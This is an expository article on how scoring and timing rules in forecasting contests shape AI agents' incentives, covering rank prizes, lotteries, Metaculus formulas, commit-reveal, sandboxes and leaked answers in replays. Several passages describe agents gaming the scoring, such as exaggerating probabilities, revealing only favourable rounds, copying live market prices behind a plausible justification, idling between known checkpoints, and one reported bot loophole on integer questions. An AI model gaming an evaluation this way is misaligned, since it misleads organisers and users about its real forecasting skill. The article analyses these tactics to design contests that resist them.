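On Polymarket, the same six models lost an average of only 1.1% between February 9 and March 9. They could search the whole exchange for markets, whereas on Kalshi they had a fixed list. The smaller losses might reflect better choices or more favourable prices, and Zhang and colleagues say their data cannot fully separate the two. The models also traded less. Grok 4.20 made 18 trades on Polymarket and lost 1.85%, even though 71.4% of its settled positions made money. Grok 4.1 Fast ranked first among the six with a return of zero because it made no trades.

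## Prizes, rankings and multiple entries

Most contests rank entrants by score and give prizes only to those at the top. An entrant wins by finishing ahead of the others, by any margin. The forecast with the best expected score may not be the one most likely to win, so a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honest forecasts.

### When only the rank counts

Suppose two agents compete for one prize on one question, and both believe that Yes has a 60% chance. If both report 60%, they tie, and a coin toss gives each a 50% chance of winning. If one reports 61% instead, it gets the better Brier score whenever the answer is Yes, so its chance of winning rises to 60%. Its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001.

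The rival can respond with 62%, and the escalation stops only when both report 100%. Neither can then improve, because any lower report wins only if the answer is No. In a larger field, an agent can instead gain by lowering its report. If ten agents all report 100%, each has a 10% chance of winning, but an agent that drops to 99% wins outright if the answer is No, which happens 40% of the time. Sempere and Lawsen make the same point about surprising outcomes, because if the likely outcome happens, everyone else will have predicted it too.

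*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. These forecasters typically do best by exaggerating their probabilities towards 0 or 100%. Well-calibrated forecasters can therefore look overconfident in a contest, but a reader who understands their incentives can correct for this.

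In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) cite a later model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. They reply that some other methods of combining forecasts are more accurate than simple averaging in practice and can use honest reports.

### Contestants who gambled

Some of the clearest evidence comes from Kaggle, a data-science contest platform. Every year it asks entrants for the probability that each team would beat every other in the US college basketball tournaments. Andrew Landgraf won in 2017 against more than 440 competitors, according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, published by his employer, Battelle. He modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games.

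*wisdom of week 20* (2017), a blog post, quotes an interview in which Landgraf explained the method. He simulated the games and the leaderboard 10,000 times, then looked for the submission that most often finished in the top five and so won a prize. He estimated that his plain forecasts had a 15% chance of a prize and his two optimised entries had a 25% chance. The gain came partly from having a second entry, so the figures don't show how much exaggeration helped on its own.

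Two years earlier, another contestant had advised entrants in a set of slides to "gamble more" by adjusting a few games by hand. Arfa (2015) observed that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done this.

*Double check your work (Kaggle Women's NCAA tournament 2019)* (2019) describes an entrant who submitted one file of plain forecasts and planned a second that gave three teams a 100% chance of winning their first games. The entrant put the chance of all three winning at about 10% and hoped that three wins would be enough for a prize. A wrong bet would have ruined the second entry's log score, but an entry that finishes last wins no less than one that just misses a prize. A coding mistake left the two files identical. After nine games, two of the three teams had won, and the entry stood 294th out of 505, while the intended version would have been 15th.

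People also gamble without a cash prize. In a contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the entrant in eighth place, Zach Stein-Perlman, told the organiser that he had accepted a slightly worse expected score to improve his chance of doing very well. The prize was "eternal glory", according to Alexander (2023), in *Who Predicted 2022?*

Honest forecasts can still rank high. In *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*, LaRock (2026) describes finishing 21st out of 3,485 Kaggle entries after deciding not to lower his model's probabilities for strong favourites. He argues that any manual adjustment worsens the Brier score on average. This is correct if the model's probabilities are accurate, but it applies to the expected score, not the chance of winning a prize.

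### Whether more questions restore honesty

Organisers often assume that a long contest solves the problem, and Sempere and Lawsen's simulations give this some support. In a simulated tournament of five questions about numerical quantities, a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others finished in the top three 13.46% of the time with honest answers, 16.2% after distorting one answer and 17.3% after distorting two. With roughly ten questions, distorting a single answer helped much less.

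*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a forecaster can sometimes gain by misreporting, however many questions there are. In the paper's counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while the others know nothing and always report 50%. The informed forecaster is far ahead and can lose only through bad luck. It improves its chance of winning by moving its reports towards 50%, which makes its score less variable. The paper compares this to a basketball team running down the clock to protect a lead.

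Suppose there are 32 questions, and the informed forecaster knows that one answer to each has a 90% chance of being right. If it reports 90%, it loses to a rival that always says 50% only if at least 10 of the likely answers turn out wrong. If it reports 70%, it loses only if at least 13 are wrong. Its risk of losing falls from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000. A person might ignore such a tiny gain, but a program tuned only to win has no reason to. Anyone using the forecasts then gets 70% where the right number is 90%.

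Monroe and colleagues also give conditions under which two contestants will be nearly honest:

- Each contestant is uncertain enough about the other's forecasts that no small change in score is likely to be decisive.
- The outcomes leave plenty of room for luck in the final scores.
- Neither contestant expects to be far ahead or far behind. Roughly, each must put its chance of winning between 20% and 80%.

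Under these conditions, each small improvement in an agent's score adds about the same amount to its chance of winning, so the agent does best by maximising its expected score. Adding questions makes the reports more honest, as long as the contestants remain evenly matched. But if one is slightly better, a long contest eventually makes the winner obvious and the third condition fails.

The result covers only two contestants. In a large field, an agent has to beat every other contestant, and at least one of them will probably be lucky. Monroe and colleagues expect even good forecasters to exaggerate in that case, as Landgraf did. They also conjecture that one of the best forecasters will still usually win a long contest, so the ranking may be sound even when individual probabilities are exaggerated.

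### Moving last with the standings in view

An agent that can see the standings can use them to decide whether to gamble or protect a lead. Suppose the agent and one rival are competing on total Brier score, with one question left. Both believe Yes has a 60% chance. The agent reports last, after its rival has reported 60%.

| Agent's position | Report that gives the best chance | Chance of winning |
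|---|---|---|
| Ahead by any amount | 60%, copying the rival | 100% |
| Level | Anything above 60% | 60% |
| 0.10 behind | 76% or more | 60% |
| 0.20 behind | Less than 40% | 40% |
| More than 0.36 behind | None | 0% |

When the agent is 0.20 behind, it has to bet on No to catch up, even though it thinks Yes is more likely. A correct forecast of Yes can gain at most 0.16 on the rival.

A simultaneous deadline stops the leader from copying its rival's forecast. If the leader is 0.20 ahead and honestly reports 60% while the rival reports 0%, the leader loses whenever the answer is No. But visible standings still give the trailing agent a reason to gamble, so the organiser also has to hide them.

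Suppose the agent knows only that its lead before the last question could be anything from −1 to +1, with every value equally likely. Let B be its Brier score on that question and B′ the rival's. It wins if its lead plus B′ − B is above zero, so its chance of winning is

½ + ½ × (expected B′ − expected B).

The agent's report affects only its own expected Brier score, so honesty is best again.

Real agents usually know more than this about their position. Outcomes are public, so anyone who can see the rivals' forecasts can work out the standings even if the organiser hides the leaderboard. To hide the standings, the organiser must also seal the forecasts. Monroe and colleagues recommend limiting what leaderboards reveal, because contestants who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to misreport.

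Kaggle's basketball contest goes further by collecting every forecast before the first game that counts, so nobody can react to the standings. Landgraf gambled anyway, which shows that a common deadline doesn't remove the incentive to stand out from a large field. Time-averaged scores partly protect against late gambles, because an extreme forecast held for the last tenth of a question's window has only a tenth of its usual effect on the score for that question. A trailing agent therefore has to start gambling earlier, when it knows less about where it will finish.

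### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks a single winner by a fixed formula can always make honest reporting strictly best. Their proof considers one question, with everyone else's forecasts fixed. Any report then leads to one of four results for the agent: it always wins, wins only on Yes, wins only on No, or never wins. The agent could report infinitely many probabilities, so many different reports must lead to the same result, and a dishonest report can do just as well as the honest one.

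Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. For one question with n entrants, it works as follows:

1. The organiser scores each forecast with a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score.
2. For each entrant, the organiser subtracts the average score of the other entrants.
3. The organiser divides that difference by n, adds 1/n, and uses the result as the entrant's chance of winning.
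4. The organiser draws the winner at random with those chances.

If Rᵢ is entrant i's score, its chance is

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average score of the others).

The differences cancel across entrants, so the chances add up to 100%, and none can be negative. Subtracting the others' scores doesn't change which report is best, just as subtracting a crowd or market benchmark doesn't. With two entrants, the formula matches the one for an agent that doesn't know its lead. In the opening example, moving from 60% to 61% now lowers an agent's chance of winning from 50% to 49.995%.

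A simpler lottery would divide each score by the sum of all the scores. Forecasters could then gain by misreporting their beliefs, because that sum depends on the outcome and so gives Yes and No different weights.

When there are several questions, the organiser averages each entrant's chances of winning across them. Honesty remains the best strategy even if the questions are related, but the best forecaster rarely wins. No entrant's chance can exceed 2/n, which is 2% in a field of 100. In that field, an agent whose Brier score is 0.05 better than the others' average would have a 1.05% chance instead of 1%. With a prize of $58,000, the size of the pool in Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, that improvement would raise the agent's expected winnings by $29. Sempere and Lawsen, who also suggest lotteries, warn that such similar odds give forecasters little reason to work hard.

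In Witkowski and colleagues' second design, each question has its own lottery, and whoever wins the most lotteries gets the prize. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, but this can take a very large number. Suppose one of ten agents has a Brier score 0.05 better than the rest. It wins 10.5% of the lotteries, against 9.9% for each rival, and would need about 26,000 questions to be two standard deviations ahead of any one rival. Comparing two agents' average Brier scores directly would take about 64 questions if the gap between their scores typically varies by 0.2 from question to question.

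Neither design works with the log score, which has no lower limit. Agents may forecast later questions after earlier ones have resolved, but in the second design the organiser must not draw any lottery until all the forecasts are in. Otherwise agents would know the standings and could gamble. The lotteries still reward waiting, because an agent that submits later with better evidence has better odds of winning.

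Other researchers accept a small amount of dishonesty to improve their chance of picking a good winner. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) calls a contest approximately truthful if a strategic forecaster would only consider reports within a set distance of its belief.

### Metaculus's prize formulas

Metaculus divides its prize pool among many forecasters rather than paying a single winner. This removes the sharp cut-off between winning and losing, but the formula for dividing the money can still reward gambling.

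Until March 2024, Metaculus used the formula from its 2022 example, which multiplies coverage by the exponential of the total relative score. The exponential undoes the log in that score. If an agent reports r and the median is m for the whole window, the agent's share on a single question is proportional to r/m if the answer is Yes and (1 − r)/(1 − m) if it is No. Apart from the division by the median, this is the improper score from the earlier die example, where exaggerating raised the expected score.

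If the median is 60% and the agent believes 80%, honestly reporting 80% gives an expected value of 1.167, while reporting 99% gives 1.325. With several independent questions, the expected values multiply, so the agent still gains by exaggerating on each one. This assumes the agent's share of the pool is small, since a forecaster who already takes most of the pool has less to gain.

The present formula makes each share proportional to the square of the forecaster's summed peer scores, with nothing for a negative total. If S is the total, then

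expected S² = (mean of S)² + variance of S.

A forecaster with a mean total of 100 therefore has an expected square of 20,000 if the standard deviation is 100, and 50,000 if it is 200. If the totals follow a normal distribution, setting negative totals to zero reduces these figures to about 19,200 and 41,600. Even if gambling lowered the mean to zero while raising the standard deviation from 100 to 200, the expected square with negative totals set to zero would be 20,000, slightly more than the original 19,200.

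Metaculus says the rule is "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. Whether this holds for an agent depends on how many points the agent expects to earn. Suppose one question is left, all the other forecasters say 60%, and the agent believes the probability is 80%.

| Points from the agent's other questions | Best report |
|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9%, the highest Metaculus allows |
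| 500 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 80.3% |

An agent that averages +10 over 50 questions has 500 points, and at that total exaggerating raises the expected square of its score by only about 0.15%. Metaculus's claim is therefore reasonable for strong forecasters in long tournaments. It does not hold for an agent that expects to finish near zero, because more questions won't raise its expected total, and a wider spread still increases its expected prize.

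Related questions also make gambling easier. An agent could take an extreme position on one election across ten questions, and the errors would not average out. Metaculus reduces the weight of questions it judges highly correlated. It also no longer pays prizes below $50 and gives that money to forecasters with higher scores. This adds a cut-off, and an agent just below it has a reason to gamble to reach it.

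### One developer with several agents

A developer can also gamble by entering several agents and relying on the best result. Suppose luck typically moves each agent's average peer score by 4 points over 100 questions, independently of the other agents. The best of ten equally skilled agents will then finish about 6 points above its true level on average.

The agents can do better by coordinating their forecasts. If each agent reports only 0% or 100%, eight agents can cover every combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions, so one of them is certain to get a perfect score. Ten questions would take 1,024 agents, which may be feasible for software because these forecasts need no research.

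*The Madness of Multiple Entries in March Madness* (2024) studied a similar problem in basketball pools, where entrants pick winners instead of giving probabilities. Its methods choose entries as a set to maximise the expected score of the best one. The best set of 100 entries had a 2.2% chance of winning a $1 million prize.

Extra entries can also help a forecaster without winning anything. Sempere and Lawsen point out that she could use puppet accounts to make bad forecasts on the same questions, which would improve her score relative to the average. Everyone else who answered those questions would benefit too, so the trick works best on questions that few of her rivals answer.

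Lotteries and shared prize pools make multiple entries more attractive than an ordinary ranking does. In a ranking, identical copies tie, but in Witkowski and colleagues' lottery, each copy starts with its own 1/n chance. A developer with ten identical agents against 99 equally good rivals would have a 9.2% chance of winning, compared with 1% for a single agent. Under Metaculus's current formula, two copies with the same positive total would together collect nearly twice as much as one.

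Metaculus's general competition rules allow one entry per person. Metaculus disqualifies anyone who enters more than once, including through other email addresses, identities or devices, and voids all their entries. The bot tournaments have a similar limit, and bot makers must also let Metaculus inspect their code and be willing to share it or describe how the bot works. Inspection could reveal near-identical bots under different names, but proving that two different-looking bots belong to the same developer would be harder.

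An organiser that allows several agents per developer can average each developer's scores. The eight agents that cover every combination would then have an average Brier score of 0.5, twice as bad as always saying 50%. Adding equally good agents would make a developer's result less dependent on luck but would not improve its expected score. But averaging would penalise a developer for entering an experimental agent alongside a good one. The organiser could instead have each developer name one agent before the contest starts, and rank only that agent.

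These rules govern the official ranking, but Sempere and Lawsen note that forecasters can choose which results to publicise. A company that enters many contests could advertise only those its agent won. Even if a lottery makes honest forecasting the best strategy for winning prize money, the company may therefore still have a reason to gamble.

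## Fixing the moment of the forecast from outside

An agent that chooses when to forecast can wait for news, look for a stale benchmark or hold back until it knows the standings. An organiser can remove most of that choice, without changing the scoring formula, by deciding when every agent forecasts. Some organisers open each question only briefly or set one deadline for everybody, and others run the agents themselves.

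### Spot scores and short windows

A spot score counts only the forecast standing at one preset moment. *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) announced a contest in which Metaculus divided $10,000 based on the forecasts standing at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on January 17. Entrants could keep revising for the rest of the year, but those revisions affected only the site's general leaderboards. Everyone had a reason to wait until that evening, but waiting gave no advantage over rivals who also waited.

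A short window reduces what a forecaster can gain by waiting. When Metaculus launched its bot tournaments in July 2024, it planned to open five to ten yes-or-no questions a day and close each one after 24 hours. Bots could not see a crowd forecast, and only the forecast standing at the close counted. By the spring 2026 season of the series, now called FutureEval, the window had shrunk to 90 minutes. Metaculus opened questions two hours apart, so that bots had to forecast at all hours. The season's rules, set out in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026), also banned human involvement in the forecasts, a ban that is harder to break when a question may open and close in the middle of the night.

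Suppose an event has a 50% chance, its outcome will be known in 60 days, and evidence arrives at a steady pace. Waiting until the end improves the expected Brier score by 0.25. Waiting through a 24-hour window improves it by one-sixtieth of that, or about 0.004, and waiting through a 90-minute window by about 0.0003. The gain can be much larger if a court ruling or an earnings release falls inside the window, so the organiser still has to close such questions before the news is due.

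When submission windows are short, a bot that is offline for two hours can miss a question entirely. Metaculus's own bots forecast on an average of 307 of the season's 327 questions. Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their spot peer scores, so a missed question earns zero. The bots Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut both averaged about 18.3 points per question, but Preseen-Atlas finished second with scores on 290 questions, while Preseen-Chestnut finished fifth with scores on 228.

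Bot makers also found a loophole unrelated to timing. Metaculus had set up some questions about whole numbers, such as monthly aircraft deliveries, as if any decimal value were possible. Some bots put all their probability on the whole numbers, which raised their scores without making their forecasts more accurate. Human forecasters had to draw their forecasts on a screen and could not easily do the same. Metaculus converted such questions to a different format when it discovered the problem. This documented case of bot makers tuning forecasts to a scoring formula makes it more plausible that they would exploit a timing rule if they could.

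### Bots and professionals at the same closing time

Fixing the moment of the forecast allows a cleaner comparison between bots and people. Ten Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their track records, also answered 99 of the 297 bot questions that counted in spring 2026. The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of that time. Neither group could see the other's forecasts, and Metaculus scored both at the close.

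Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten bots that had scored highest on the other questions and compared this team with the combined Pros. On a question that resolved Yes, the bot team's score was

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

The average was −1.25, meaning the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the Pros did. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could be better. In the second quarter of 2025, the average had been −20.03, or about 18% less probability. However, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot.

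The Pros still had longer to think and could discuss their forecasts with one another, while the bots had fresher news than any Pro who answered on the first day and never updated. On the evenly moving 60-day question, a three-day delay improves the Brier score by about 0.0125.

ForecastBench compares human and AI forecasts made much further apart in time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the comparison still uses the superforecasters' forecasts from 2024, and the institute acknowledges that it becomes less reliable over time. FutureEval has far fewer questions, but its two teams answered the same ones with the same closing time.

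### One deadline for a whole set of questions

ForecastBench's organisers publish 500 questions at midnight UTC every two weeks, and teams have until 23:59:59 the same day to upload their forecasts (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*). This stops teams from gaining an advantage by waiting another week, but a team that submits in the evening can still use that day's news.

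On market questions, an agent can also look up the latest price. ForecastBench supplies a price for each of these questions, but that price is ten days old by the due date. On 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found that the supplied price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price had 0.0767. An agent that copies the market price could therefore improve its score by about 0.0076 with a single web request. For comparison, the superforecasters beat the due-date price by 0.0173 on the questions they answered.

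Good Judgment suspects that some entrants fetch live prices in this way. Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the live price doesn't prove that an agent copied it. The organiser could remove the advantage by giving every agent the same fresh price shortly before the deadline.

FutureX, a benchmark of live questions for AI agents, runs weekly rounds. The set for August 19 to 25, 2026 in *Futurex Online* gives each question its own end time. A question on electronics company Keysight's quarterly revenue ended at 8:05 a.m. China time on the first day, while the latest questions ran until midnight on the last day. If agents could answer each question just before it ended, they would have more than six extra days of news for the latest questions. A common deadline for the whole set removes that advantage, but it must fall before the first question ends.

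A single round is weak evidence of skill, even when everyone meets the same deadline. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, 2026) entered one system in four consecutive FutureX rounds, and it placed fourth, second, first and sixth. They compare ranks rather than raw scores across weeks because the questions and their difficulty change each week.

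### Sealing forecasts until the deadline

A common deadline does not stop an agent from copying a rival that answers early. Foresight Arena prevents this with commit-reveal, which works in three steps:

1. The agent writes down its probabilities for every market in the round and adds a random 32-byte number, called a salt. It runs these and the round number through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly turn back into the forecasts. It submits only the fingerprint before the deadline.
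2. After the deadline, the agent submits the probabilities and the salt.
3. The contract, a program on the blockchain, recomputes the fingerprint and accepts the forecasts only if it matches the one submitted earlier.

The salt is necessary because rivals could otherwise guess the forecasts. An agent that rounds to the nearest 5% has 21 possible answers for each market and about 1.8 billion combinations for a round of seven markets. A computer could try them all to find the one that matches the fingerprint.

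The procedure prevents agents from copying sealed forecasts or changing their own after the deadline, and it prevents the organiser from quietly altering the record. It does not stop agents from waiting to submit, and it may encourage them to wait, because an agent that commits early cannot revise. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov advise developers to seek information that the market has not yet priced in. Such information loses its value quickly, so their reference agent waits until the last ten minutes. If every agent does the same, the comparison is fair because they all have nearly the same news, but nobody gets an early forecast.

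### What an unopened forecast should cost

Commit-reveal gives the agent a second timing decision, because the agent can see what happens after the deadline before deciding whether to open its forecast. If a market resolves in that interval, an agent that forecast badly has an incentive to keep its forecast sealed.

Suppose a round has one market, the agent believes Yes has a 60% chance, and the outcome becomes known before the reveal deadline. The table shows the agent's expected Brier score if it reveals its forecast only when doing so improves its score.

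| Treatment of an unopened forecast | Honest report of 60% | Report of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the average | 0.16 | 0 |
| Scored as 50% (0.25) | 0.196 | 0.10 |
| Worst possible score (1) | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Honest forecasting is the agent's best strategy only if a forecast left sealed receives the worst possible score. Scoring a blank as 50% works reasonably well for questions an agent skips in advance, but here the agent can see the result before deciding whether to reveal its forecast. It can submit 100% and, if that turns out to be wrong, keep the forecast sealed and take the milder score for 50%.

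A Foresight Arena agent puts all its forecasts for a round under one fingerprint, so it must open all of them or none. This limits selective opening but doesn't prevent it. For example, an agent with no edge over the market might make forecasts that differ from the price by 15 points, the gap that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov treat as typical. In a round of seven markets at roughly even odds, its Alpha Score would be equally likely to be positive or negative. If the agent opened only the positive rounds and the average left out unopened ones, the agent would show an average edge of about 0.047. By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, a true edge of that size would take only about 63 forecasts to detect.

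The worst possible score also punishes accidental failures. An agent that usually scores 0.20 and fails to open one round in 50 would add 0.016 to its average, more than the differences between leading models that the benchmark is meant to measure. The organiser can reduce this risk by giving agents several hours to open their forecasts, but ending that period before any market could resolve. Prices would still move during those hours and give agents some idea of how they had done, so the organiser would still need the penalty.

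Alternatively, the agent could give the forecasts and the salt to a third party at the start, with instructions to open them automatically. Agents could then not hide bad rounds, and a crash after the deadline would not stop the forecasts from being opened. But participants would have to trust the third party not to reveal the forecasts early, and Foresight Arena was designed to avoid that kind of trust.

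### Running the agent's code

If the organiser runs the forecasting system, the agent doesn't need to meet a deadline. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a model leaderboard for which Metaculus runs major AI models with a fixed prompt on most of its open questions, so the companies that built them don't choose when the models answer. To test other people's agents this way, the organiser needs their code.

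Numinous, which took over Infinite Games' place on the Bittensor network, has miners submit agents instead of forecasts. Its evaluators run the agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with a fixed set of tools. In CrunchDAO's hosted version, each agent must return a probability within a set time after the system calls it about an event, so miners can no longer submit early or late.

The sandbox also limits how much agents' evidence can differ. CrunchDAO's *Numinous Crunch Challenge* gives agents no direct internet access. Every web search, news request or call to a language model passes through a gateway that permits only listed services. On one of the contest's two tracks, which makes up 65% of the final score, agents can use even fewer services. An agent therefore couldn't use a private news feed that runs five minutes ahead of everyone else's unless the gateway offered it.

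Only agents registered before an event arrives can forecast it, so nobody can build a special agent after reading the question. But entrants can update a registered agent at any time. Someone who expects a question about a coming election could research the election by hand and write the conclusion into the agent's code. Entrants also pay for most outside services through their own accounts, so a well-funded entrant can buy more research in the same few minutes.

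Agents can also still copy the current market price, because they receive it along with the question. To discourage this, the contest has a language model grade each agent's written reasoning, and that grade makes up 45% of the final score. An agent that only repeats the price should get a poor grade, but a capable model could copy the price and then write a convincing justification.

The main drawback for entrants is having to hand over their code, which rival miners can also read on the Bittensor network. Metaculus's bot tournaments require a less demanding inspection, which may attract entrants who would never submit their code to a sandbox.

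A hackathon run by Prophet Arena (2026) followed the same order of events on a smaller scale. Teams had about 32 hours in May 2026 to build a forecasting system. The organisers accepted no late submissions and then evaluated the entries for two weeks. Because teams had to finish their systems before the evaluation started, they could not wait for the news before deciding what to enter.

### Replays and leaked answers

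An organiser who controls the agent and its tools can also test the agent on past events. The organiser picks a date, hides everything published later and asks for a forecast. Every agent then answers at the same simulated moment, and the organiser can score the forecasts immediately. FutureSim did this with a news archive. An archive doesn't reveal later information as long as its dates are right, but it contains much less than the open web.

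If the agent searches the live web instead, it may find the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that such leaks make it hard to know whether a model is predicting an event or looking up its outcome. A leak in effect turns the forecast into an extremely late submission, made after the question has resolved.

Chai and colleagues measured how large the effect can be. They tested agents built on five language models on 61 past questions from FutureX, first with the open web and then with a filter that removed search results and pages containing later information. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

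| Model | Open web | Filtered web |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.1 | 35.0 |
| GLM-5 | 67.5 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.4-medium | 64.4 | 33.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 27.1 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 47.8 | 22.8 |

Every score fell by 25 to 37 points, roughly half of its original value or more. Only GLM-5 and GPT-5.4-medium swapped places in the ranking. This is somewhat reassuring for readers who only want to know which model is best, but five models are too few to show that leaks usually leave rankings intact.

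Filtering by publication date would not have been enough. A search engine typically attaches one date to each page, but the content can change afterwards. For example, Yahoo Finance's page of Apple's past share prices has an old address and an old date, but its table extends to the present. An agent asked to forecast Apple's price on a past day could read the answer from a page that appeared to predate that day. News sites also add results to earlier articles.

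Chai and colleagues therefore had a language model filter each search result and page before the agent saw it. The filter has access to the correct answer and removes anything that reveals it or carries a date after the cutoff. They acknowledge that some later information can still get through and that the filter may remove legitimate evidence. Removing legitimate evidence could bias what remains. If one early article correctly picked the eventual winner and another picked the loser, the filter is more likely to remove the first, leaving the agent with worse evidence than was available at the time.

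Across 11 runs, the filtered scores correlated at 0.92 with scores in a live FutureX round. But the runs came from only five methods and one week, and the methods ranged widely in quality. The result supports using replays to tell strong systems from weak ones, but it doesn't show that replays can separate two systems that differ by a point or two.

Even rare leaks can affect close comparisons. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) discusses an AI system with a Brier score of 0.108 on two past ForecastBench rounds, compared with 0.111 for the superforecaster median. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If an agent reads 20 results per question and leaks occur independently, it will see at least one on about 28% of questions. Leaks probably cluster on a few questions, so the real share may be much lower. But if leaked answers cut a typical Brier score of 0.11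 to zero on 3% of the questions, they would account for the system's whole lead. Metaculus does not accept such results as conclusive evidence that AI has matched the best human forecasters.

### Checkpoints for agents that should keep watching

All these methods make it harder to see whether an agent notices news and revises its forecast without being asked. Good Judgment correctly lists updating among the things ForecastBench does not measure, since an agent that answers once and then shuts down is not penalized. Metaculus leaves updating to its separate Market Pulse contest.

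One compromise is to score each question at several fixed checkpoints. Prophet Arena and Forecast-Dojo both used scheduled dates, but the organisers prompted the model for a new forecast each time, so neither test shows whether the model would have noticed the news by itself. To measure that, the organiser has to read the agent's standing forecast without prompting the agent first.

Agents that know the checkpoint dates can still ignore the news between them. In the earlier 60-day question, news arrives halfway through and a slow agent responds five days late. With checkpoints on days 20, 40 and 60, the slow agent gets the same score as one that responded at once. An agent could even switch itself off between checkpoints and restart just before each one.

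Random checkpoints that the agent doesn't know about would remove this option. If the organiser draws three days at random, there is about a 23% chance that at least one falls within the five-day delay. The slow agent loses an average of 0.013 per checkpoint, the same as it would lose under a score averaged over all 60 days. An agent therefore has the same incentive to keep its forecast current as under time averaging, although the organiser reads only three forecasts per question. The scores are noisier, however, because the checkpoints will often miss the delay on any one question, so the organiser needs many questions to measure the difference.

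The draw has to meet a few conditions:

- The organiser must choose the dates before the question opens, so that the news can't influence them. Publishing a hash of the dates in advance would let agents verify later that nobody had changed them.
- The dates must cover the whole scheduled window, and any checkpoint after an early resolution should count as zero, as under score truncation.
- Agents must not learn that the last checkpoint has passed, because they would then have no reason to keep updating.

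Many of the geopolitical events on Numinous resolve far in the future, so it requests repeated forecasts before then and scores them against Polymarket probabilities. Agents get feedback long before the event resolves, but they score best by predicting the market's price, even when they have good reason to think it is wrong. If Numinous instead scored these forecasts against the event's outcome, agents would again do best by reporting what they believe, but they would have to wait until the event resolved to get their scores.
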